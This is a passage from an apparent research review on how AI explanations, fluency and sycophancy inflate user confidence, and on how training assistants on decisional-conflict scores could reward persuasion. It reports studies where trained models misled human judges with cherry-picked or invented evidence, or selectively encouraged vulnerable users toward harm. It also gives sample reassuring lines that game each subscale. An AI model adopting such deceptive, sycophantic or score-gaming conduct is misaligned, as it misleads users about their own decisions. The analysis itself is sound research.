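Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people react when they don't get an answer. They showed 599 adults in the United States 18 factual questions, one at a time, with responses that two AI models had written in advance. Some answers were true and others deliberately false. In four of the five groups, the system also refused to answer two or four of the questions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

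Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2. When the system refused only twice and gave a reason, such as conflicting information, the average rose to 1.91. When it refused four times, giving reasons made little difference.

Participants had also answered six questions about their need for closure. The table shows the estimated differences between ratings for people whose need for closure was one standard deviation below the average, at the average or one standard deviation above it.

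| Difference in ratings | Low need for closure | Average | High need for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: answers minus refusals | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| Satisfaction: true minus false answers | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Perceived accuracy: true minus false answers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

People preferred an answer to a refusal by almost the same amount at every level of need for closure, so a dislike of uncertainty isn't needed to explain the preference. But people with a high need for closure were worse at telling true answers from false ones, and they gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused.

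The questions were not the participants' own, and nobody had to make a decision. A refusal also leads to no answer, whereas an assistant that first asked Dennis about his job would delay its answer to improve it.

Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, studied an assistant that asked questions. Young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking with an agent built on GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of two studies, which 224 people completed, both groups wrote about 1,400 words each. The agent's users ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. A month later, they reported exploring a somewhat wider range of careers. Talking to an AI therefore doesn't always make people settle sooner.

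But the agent pressed participants to decide. The form had one prompt for each decision, while the agent often asked again when someone hesitated. In one exchange, it asked a participant to choose between seeking advice and applying for many jobs, and the participant wanted to do both. The agent approved, then asked which they would realistically try first. The participant guessed seeking advice, "maybe next week".

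Participants who received the most demands for a decision reported the most doubt at the end. The demands may have caused the doubt, since people can give an answer under pressure without believing in it. But hesitant people also gave the agent more occasions to ask again. The researchers adjusted for initial doubt, but this may not fully separate the two explanations. If pressure does cause doubt, an assistant could push someone into a premature choice and raise their DCS score.

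Neither study directly tests whether assistants cause premature closure. Nepal and colleagues looked at how many career options participants still had open at the end, but that number doesn't show whether anyone had settled too early. The conversations show that an assistant can ask many questions and still rarely question a plan. The agent's instructions called for gently challenging questions, yet only 1.2% of its turns raised a doubt or difficulty that the participant had not mentioned. More than half of the participants never received such a challenge. If Dennis's assistant had asked him twice whether he preferred surgery or exercises, he could have answered both times without thinking about kneeling.

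## Do AI explanations and fluent answers raise confidence more than accuracy?

Dennis was surer after his evening with the assistant than before it. He had also learned that serious complications are rare. His added confidence would be fine if it matched what he had learned. To find out whether it usually does, researchers have people answer questions with an AI's help, ask how confident they are, and check the answers.

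Discussions of this research often mix up three different results. The table illustrates them with invented numbers.

| Result | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, and confidence rises faster | From 50% to 65% | From 60% to 85% |
| Only confidence rises | 50% throughout | From 60% to 75% |
| People accept the AI's wrong answers | From 50% to 30% on questions the AI gets wrong | May rise, fall or stay the same |

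People are better off using AI if it raises their accuracy as well as their confidence, even if they still overrate themselves. If it raises only their confidence, they gain nothing and may stop checking, and accepting wrong answers can leave them worse off than if they had never asked.

### Better scores and the same overestimate

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each question. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right.

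Much of this error seems to have come from overrating ChatGPT. Participants guessed that it would have got 17.7 right on its own, but it averaged about 13.7 over 100 runs. Most of them described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Someone who does that and overrates the AI will also overrate their own score.

But people also overestimate their scores on this test without AI. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues therefore included a group without it, and they promised both groups extra money for estimating their scores accurately. These are the averages for the 245 people with AI and the 207 without:

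| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Participants' own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 73.0 | 82.6 |

In the second study, both groups overestimated their scores by nearly the same amount, so accuracy and confidence had risen together. The evidence that AI makes people more overconfident comes from the first study, whose comparison group came from another team's earlier experiment. In a statistical model, the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong in the first study as in that earlier sample, but it did not clearly differ between the two groups in the second study.

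More worryingly, the last row of the table shows that people with AI made fewer mistakes but were almost 10 points more confident in the ones they made. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers to check. Between a right and a wrong answer from the same person, confidence was higher for the right one only about 62% of the time, compared with 61% without AI and 50% by guessing.

People who use AI can also underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many questions they would get right on a final test scored out of six. Every group did better than it predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 of a question, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant did so by 0.53. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

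### Longer explanations, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that confidence can rise when accuracy does not. In two sets of experiments, 301 Americans read an AI's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers picked questions that ranged from easy to hard for the AI, and it got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right.

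With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the AI's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones, rating the right one higher in about 59 or 60 of 100 comparisons. The models' internal probabilities, which chatbot users normally don't see, were higher for the right answer in about 75 to 78 of 100. The explanations therefore left out available information about which answers were doubtful.

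In the second set of experiments, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the middle ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the AI's level of confidence in it. People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54 in 100 with the longest explanations and 57 in 100 with the shortest.

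The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. If a model is nearly always right, confidence in its long answers will usually be justified. But the finding still matters when a model lacks facts it needs. Dennis's assistant could have written 500 accurate words about knee surgery without being told that he was a gardener, and a longer reply might well have made him more confident in its recommendation.

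### Accepting wrong answers

A longer explanation could still be useful if it helped people spot mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The study used AI systems that classified or chose answers and then justified them, and it predates today's chatbots.

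Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the same problem using a chatbot that sometimes gave faulty answers, in three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants solved only about 31% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, even when its advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender".

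In a further experiment with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Accurate advice offset some of the harm from time pressure, but faulty advice lowered accuracy whether or not people were rushed. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more, or who got less enjoyment from thinking, followed its advice more. Similarly, in the DECISIONS survey, patients who trusted their doctor more felt better informed.

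Following an AI can still be sensible. If an AI is right on a share *q* of questions, a person's overall accuracy is

accuracy = *q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *B*

where *A* is the person's accuracy when the AI is right and *B* is their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose that someone solves 50% of the puzzles alone, 85% with correct advice and 31% with faulty advice. If the AI is right nine times in ten, this person will solve almost 80% of the puzzles. They will do better with the AI than without it as long as it is right more than about 35% of the time.

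The calculation depends on knowing how often the AI is right about the kind of question being asked. An assistant that correctly answers 95 of 100 factual questions about knee replacement may be right far less often about who should have the surgery.

### When agreement looks like evidence

Chatbots tend to agree too readily with users' opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that this could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, if they don't realise that the chatbot is choosing evidence to fit their opinion.

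A number puzzle illustrates the argument. Anna sees the sequence 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind it. She thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Suppose 1,000 sequences of even numbers are possible, and 50 of them go up by two.

1. Anna tells the chatbot that she thinks the numbers go up by two.
2. The chatbot, wanting to be helpful, offers an example that fits her guess, such as 8-10-12.
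3. Anna assumes that the chatbot picked a sequence at random from those that follow the true rule. If her guess is right, the chance of getting this one was 1 in 50. If any even numbers will do, it was 1 in 1,000.
4. The example is therefore 20 times more likely under her guess, so she should now be about 95% sure of it. After a second example of the same kind she should be 99.75% sure.

But the chatbot would have chosen these examples whatever the true rule was, so they were no evidence for it. Suppose half of a large group start with the right guess and half with the wrong one. If the chatbot gives everyone examples that fit their guess, both halves will become almost certain, but the group as a whole will be no closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result by showing that the average belief, taken over all the guesses people might make and all the examples they might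 get, does not change.

They then gave a similar puzzle to 557 people, whose first sequence was also 2-4-6. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and after each of the first two a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions:

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
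|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot were only a fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random sequences. The ordinary chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. The confidence comparison is less reliable than the success-rate comparison, because 16.1% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The people who dropped out may have been the least sure.

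A choice between treatments has no hidden rule to discover, but people base it partly on beliefs that can be wrong. If Dennis had said that he expected to return to work as before, an obliging assistant could have told him about patients who went back within a few months. Those examples might all be true and still make him more confident in a false expectation.

### Facts that all point one way

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, examines beliefs that people already hold. In three experiments, 3,285 participants discussed political topics such as gun control with a chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first rated their position and how certain they were of it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that validated their beliefs, one that challenged them,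 or one without special instructions.

Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people more certain and more extreme, while the challenging one had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues traced the increase in certainty to the validating chatbot's one-sided choice of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversation to its validation. People also saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, so they were less likely to suspect a slanted selection of facts when it favoured their own side.

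Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied more personal advice. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, they then measured how such endorsement affects the people who receive it.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community, then rated how right they thought they were. Those who read the reply that took their side gave ratings about 62% higher in one experiment and 43% higher in the other. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to an agreeable chatbot gave ratings 25% higher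 than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These figures compare agreeing replies with critical ones. The critical replies probably made people feel less in the right than they would have without any advice, so the effect of agreement alone may be smaller than these percentages. In the third experiment, nobody could establish who had been in the right.

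The agreeable reply had much the same effect in neutral language as in warm, human-sounding language. "It's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," Lee told reporters, according to Fortune (2026). It also made no difference whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. But the more objective they considered the adviser, the more its agreement affected them.

Dennis's assistant was friendly, but these experiments suggest that a dry reply with the same one-sided content could have made him just as sure.

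### Why a smooth answer feels right

Both the choice of facts and the length of an answer contribute to the effect. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, extra words raised confidence but did not help people judge the answer. The researchers did not test why, but people may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. That assumption is often fair for a human expert but poor for an AI, which can produce a long answer to almost anything in seconds.

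Ease of reading probably contributes too. People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true when it is easy to process, and difficulty often makes them stop and check. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent AI answers remove these signs of difficulty, so that people accept an answer instead of verifying it, especially if they are new to the subject. A patient who gets stuck on a table of surgical risks may realise that she doesn't understand them. If an assistant turns the table into two clear sentences, she may understand the risks better, or she may just stop noticing what she doesn't understand.

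In a 2025 study, *As Confidence Aligns*, people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and the shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, cites this study.

Finally, people may feel sure because they believe they have thought hard. Barden and Petty (2008), in *The Mere Perception of Elaboration Creates Attitude Certainty*, found that people who thought they had considered an issue more carefully were more certain of their attitude, even when they had done no more thinking than others. They called this the thoughtfulness heuristic. It fits the later experiments in which students felt clearer about their attitude after receiving a false score for how well their thoughts matched their values.

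An evening of typing questions and reading replies could easily create this impression. Dennis spent as long with his assistant as Ruth did with hers, and he may remember going into the matter thoroughly. Nobody seems to have tested whether conversations with an AI raise certainty in this way. In a related study, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planned events such as a camping trip and could take advice from an AI. The advice made them more confident in the plan they had just made but not in their plans for other events. Their confidence in themselves also rose when they turned the advice down, perhaps because they saw they could manage without it. The feeling of having done the work may therefore raise confidence whether or not the AI contributed anything.

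### Designs that make people less sure, or more careful

Wording can lower confidence as well as raise it. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident in an AI's answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the AI's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

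However, their own answers were no more accurate. Participants agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right in 39%. The participants had no specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

If the assistant had told Dennis that it was unsure about surgery because it didn't know what his work involved, he could have supplied the missing fact himself. In a preference-sensitive decision, patients often know things that the AI needs, so an expression of doubt should be more useful when it includes a reason they can act on.

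Designers can also make people think before they see an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy thinking also benefited more.

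Studies of other kinds of help have found similar results. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) reported eight experiments with 2,440 people on how well they could tell their own ability apart from outside help. People judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it. Struggling briefly with a question probably shows people how far they would have got alone.

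Buçinca and others have since tried explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the user would probably have made. In a study with 628 participants, these explanations improved people's ability to make similar decisions on their own, compared with explanations of the AI's choice alone, without making decisions taken with the AI less accurate. The study tested learning more than overreliance. For a knee patient, the equivalent would be an AI that first asked which treatment he was leaning towards and why, then explained what would make the other one the better choice.

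People may not welcome such replies. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants consistently preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues found the same preference. A preprint of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality. A developer who relies on users' ratings would therefore have reason to drop the designs that make people most careful.

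### Chatbot decision aids and the DCS

Most of these experiments used puzzles, trivia or opinions. Few researchers have assessed a chatbot decision aid with the DCS, and none seem to have used SURE. Tundealao and colleagues used the DCS and a knowledge test in their trial of a chatbot they developed for cancer survivors.

The trial compared 15 patients who used the chatbot with 13 who received only a letter recommending an appointment with a genetic counsellor. All of them had a type of cancer for which national guidelines recommend genetic testing. After six months, the results were as follows:

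| | Letter only | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the genetic test | 1 of 13 | 11 of 15 |
| Average DCS score | 53.3 | 33.4 |
| Average regret score (0 to 100) | 37.1 | 17.5 |

Knowledge did not differ noticeably between the groups.

The chatbot may have raised patients' confidence without adding to their knowledge, but there are several other possible explanations for this pattern. Most patients with the chatbot had already made their decision, had the test and received the results when they filled in the scale. Seven results were negative and four were inconclusive, and Tundealao and colleagues think this reassurance probably contributed to the better scores. Most patients who had only the letter had not been tested, and some may still have been deciding. Patients in either group could also have looked up the answers to the knowledge questions, which they had seen at the start.

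With so few patients, the true difference in scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 37 points. The researchers did not measure decisional conflict before the trial, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The chatbot also favoured testing. After feedback from early users, the developers had it describe testing as "highly recommended" instead of asking whether people wanted it. Some early users had found the prototype too forceful, so the developers added an option to take more time. A recommendation is easier to defend here than in Dennis's case, because the guidelines favour testing for all these patients. But the recommendation alone could have lowered the DCS score, and the trial did not measure whether patients' choices fitted their values. The chat logs contained no incorrect information, so false facts do not explain the result.

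Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same facts through the same chatbot and having it recommend an option to only one group. If both groups did equally well on a knowledge test before choosing, but the group with the recommendation had lower DCS scores, the recommendation would have made people surer without making them better informed. Measuring how well people's choices fit their values would show whether it had also steered some of them towards the wrong choice.

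Such a trial would need patients whose scores could still fall. *Previsit Preparation for Shared Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Screening in Primary Care*, a small pilot study of a simpler technology, compared a paper decision aid with the same aid plus automated text messages. The median DCS score fell from 40 to 0 with the paper aid alone, so at least half of the patients in that group ended with the lowest possible score. With the messages added, the median fell from 50 to 20. The size of the fall did not differ significantly between the groups.

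## What happens if an assistant is trained to make users report clarity?

Researchers have so far used the DCS to judge existing chatbots. A developer could also use it to train one, by rewarding the assistant whenever users' scores fell. Good decision support often lowers scores, so this reward could encourage helpfulness. But persuasion can lower them too, and training would favour whatever lowered them most.

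### When a measure becomes a target

The DCS score would then be a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a developer optimises in place of the thing they want. Suppose a school wants its pupils to read well, and pupils who read a lot do well on a vocabulary test. The school starts paying teachers according to the test results. Teachers then drill the word list, so results rise but pupils read no better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

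The test was never a perfect measure of reading, but this did little harm while nobody had a reason to raise scores without improving reading. The DCS may be similar. In the pregnancy-scan study by Lust and colleagues, women who had made an informed choice had somewhat lower scores, but nobody had designed their counselling to produce low scores. If somebody had, lower scores might no longer have been linked to informed choice.

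Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply gets a reward score, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. For a reflection assistant, developers could instead train the second model to predict how much a conversation would lower the user's DCS score. If users who happened to receive reassuring replies reported less conflict, training would make reassuring replies more common, even if nobody intended the assistant to persuade users.

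### A shortcut for every subscale

The table splits the fall in Dennis's invented score, from 54.7 to 25, among the five subscales, with an example of what an assistant could say to cause each part.

| Subscale | What the assistant could say | Fall in Dennis's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | "This is a routine operation, and you now know everything you need to." | 4.7 |
| Values clarity | "Getting rid of the pain is clearly what matters most to you." | 7.8 |
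| Support | "You don't have to work this out alone." | 1.6 |
| Uncertainty | "Surgery is the right choice for you." | 9.4 |
| Effective decision | "You've made a thoughtful choice that fits your values." | 6.3 |

Reassurance can improve the informed subscore because Dennis rates whether he knows the risks without having to name them. If the assistant instead told him about lasting pain and difficulty kneeling, he might feel less informed. Something similar happened in *PreCare* (2025), a study of AI assistants for people planning their future medical care. Several participants said the assistants made them more confident, but one preferred to do without them because they "made me realize that I didn't fully understand my options". Training an assistant to improve DCS scores would penalise it for helping that participant realise this.

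The assistant can improve the values clarity subscore by telling Dennis what his values are. If it says that pain relief matters most to him, he will recognise the description, because he has complained about pain. It may be true, but he has not compared relief with being able to kneel at work, and hearing his priorities from someone else gives him less reason to work them out.

Warmth has little effect on Dennis's support subscore because he already felt fairly well supported, but it could still affect his other answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, argues that models trained on approval learn to confuse emotional support with endorsing the user's beliefs. A frightened patient might likewise take kindness as a sign that his plan is sound.

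The firm recommendation accounts for the largest part of the fall. It can change his answers to all three statements about certainty, including the one that says the decision is easy, because a decision is easy when someone else has made it. An honest account of the trade-off might leave all three answers unchanged, as it did for Joan.

An assistant could lower Dennis's scores on the last four statements by praising his decision. Just before he filled in the scale, it could tell him that his choice was informed and showed what was important to him. It could learn to do this without seeing the questionnaire, because training would reinforce any closing remarks that tended to come before low scores.

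Much of this would be appropriate at the end of a conversation like Ruth's. Even in Dennis's case, someone checking the transcript for false statements might find few, because the main fault is that nobody mentioned kneeling.

### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how far training could shift an assistant from deliberation to persuasion. The numbers are invented. The assistant has one unit of effort, which could stand for the length of a conversation. It spends a share *q* on helping the user deliberate and the remaining share *p* on persuasion, so *q* + *p* = 1. The DCS score falls by

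10√*q* + 20√*p*

The square roots mean that each kind of effort has diminishing returns, so the first minute of reassurance does more than the tenth. The model also assumes that persuasion lowers the score twice as much as the same amount of deliberation. These are the results for six ways of dividing the effort:

| Share spent on persuasion | Fall due to deliberation | Fall due to persuasion | Total fall |
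|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.4 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The best split is where a little more effort would lower the score equally whether it went to deliberation or persuasion. More deliberation lowers the score at a rate of 5/√*q*, and more persuasion at a rate of 10/√*p*. These rates are equal when *p* is four times *q*, which gives *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2.

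A developer who optimised the score would therefore end up with an assistant that puts four fifths of its effort into persuasion. In a trial, the score would fall by 22.4 points with this assistant and by 10 with one that only helped people deliberate, so the first would look more than twice as good. But deliberation would account for only 4.5 points of its fall, compared with all 10 for the other assistant.

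The result depends heavily on how strong persuasion is. If deliberation has strength *a* and persuasion has strength *b*, the best share of effort to put into persuasion is *b*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²). That share is one half when the strengths are equal and one fifth when persuasion is half as strong as deliberation. It never reaches zero only because a square root rises so steeply at first. With a different curve, weak persuasion might not be worth any effort.

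Another assumption of the model is that the two kinds of effort compete. If users were willing to talk for as long as it took, an assistant could do both in full without reducing deliberation. But someone who has just heard a firm recommendation may well end the conversation.

The model's third assumption is that deliberation lowers the score. But deliberation might raise the score of a gardener who first hears about kneeling from the assistant. The assistant would then get the lowest score by only persuading and never mentioning kneeling. Nobody has measured how strongly persuasion or deliberation affects DCS scores, so the model shows only that a large shift is possible.

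### What training on approval has done

Researchers have tested the same idea with a different proxy, people's approval of what a model writes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then paid people to judge whether each answer or program was correct, within three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their work more often and accepted far more of their mistakes:

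| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers had become harder to fault, because the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with cherry-picked or invented evidence. The judges had not become careless, since they spent about as long on each question as before and slightly longer on each program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people much less, so the problem came from rewarding an imperfect proxy.

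These models are far weaker than today's, and three minutes is too short to read the passages properly. A patient may have more time but, unlike the researchers, can't look up the right answer afterwards.

A later experiment was closer to decision support. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping assistants, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products.

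| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase counted as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable product as 1. Before they learned the outcome, the two groups were about equally satisfied, although one group had chosen much worse. Among people who used the second assistant, those who were more satisfied at that point had tended to choose better, but Liang and colleagues found no such link for the first assistant.

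The DCS could lose its value in the same way. A score of 25 might be weak evidence of deliberation after a patient reads a leaflet, but no evidence after he talks to an assistant trained to produce that score. The shopping study had only ten scenarios and gave people their requirements in advance, so it can't show how large the effect would be for a patient who is still working out what he wants.

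### Different treatment for different users

An average score can also hide which users an assistant persuades. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Some of these users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking. The models learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation.

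In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy did not reveal the difference.

No real people took part in the study, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. The study shows what training can produce, but not how often it does. Still, a reflection assistant could easily pick up such cues. Ruth asks what usually happens to people in her position, whereas Dennis asks what he should do. If users like Ruth reported more clarity after a careful discussion and users like Dennis after a firm recommendation, training would teach the assistant to respond to each group in that way, and a reviewer who read only Ruth's conversation would find nothing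 wrong.

### Approval in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was the company's own early assessment, and it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

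Users of Anthropic's Claude also tend to approve of conversations that could undermine their judgment. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their values with the AI's or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. But about 5% of health and wellness conversations had at least moderate potential for one of these problems.

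The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often because they expressed regret, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Dennis would probably give his assistant a thumbs-up for the same reason.

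These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They may just have liked getting direct help.

### Does the reward always favour persuasion?

Training on human preferences can make a model more or less agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when each happens. A small amount of training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief if replies that agree with it receive a higher reward on average than replies that correct it, and less likely if the corrections receive the higher reward.

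Researchers tested whether reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had earned the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

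Training on the DCS would likewise increase persuasion in conversations where persuasive replies lowered the score more than careful ones, and reduce it elsewhere. Rewarding clarity could work well for someone confused about a simple fact, because he may become clearer mainly through a good explanation. The danger is greatest for people like Joan, because information can't remove their conflict.

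Ordinary preference training may also contribute less to sycophancy than people usually assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers.

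Anthropic's study suggests the same. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write up to 32 replies to prompts that invited it to take over the user's judgement, then kept the reply that a standard preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way made little difference to how often Claude took over the user's judgement. The preference model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why its scores, unlike users' own ratings, didn't favour replies that did this.

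Neither team tested a reward based only on users' feelings, so neither result shows that rewarding reported clarity would be safe. The findings of Yang and colleagues also suggest that a developer's starting model would already tend to agree with people, so removing the reward would not by itself make the assistant neutral.

### Would anyone train on the DCS?

No AI company is publicly known to train an assistant on DCS scores. Researchers use the scale to evaluate their tools, as Tundealao and colleagues did in their chatbot trial. *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations* (2025) compares automatic ratings of consultations with patients' DCS scores, but does not train a model to lower those scores. Few patients fill in a 16-item questionnaire after a conversation, so thumbs-up ratings are much easier to collect for training.

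A company can also optimise a measure without training on it. Suppose it builds six versions of an assistant, one for each row of the table in the worked illustration, and releases the one whose users' scores fall most. It will pick the version that puts 80% of its effort into persuasion. Choosing between six versions optimises the measure less strongly than training on millions of conversations, but companies release new versions often, and each choice builds on the last.

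The withdrawn GPT-4o update is an example of such a choice. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. A hospital choosing between chatbots by comparing average DCS scores could make the same mistake.

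### Mixed rewards and separate checks

Developers rarely optimise only one quantity, and adding others can help. Suppose the developer in the worked illustration also rewards results on a knowledge test, and that deliberation raises that reward by 30√*q* while persuasion doesn't affect it. Deliberation now has a combined strength of 40, against 20 for persuasion, so the best split reverses and 80% of the effort goes to deliberation. The DCS score falls by 17.9 points instead of 22.4, but the part due to deliberation doubles from 4.5 to 8.9.

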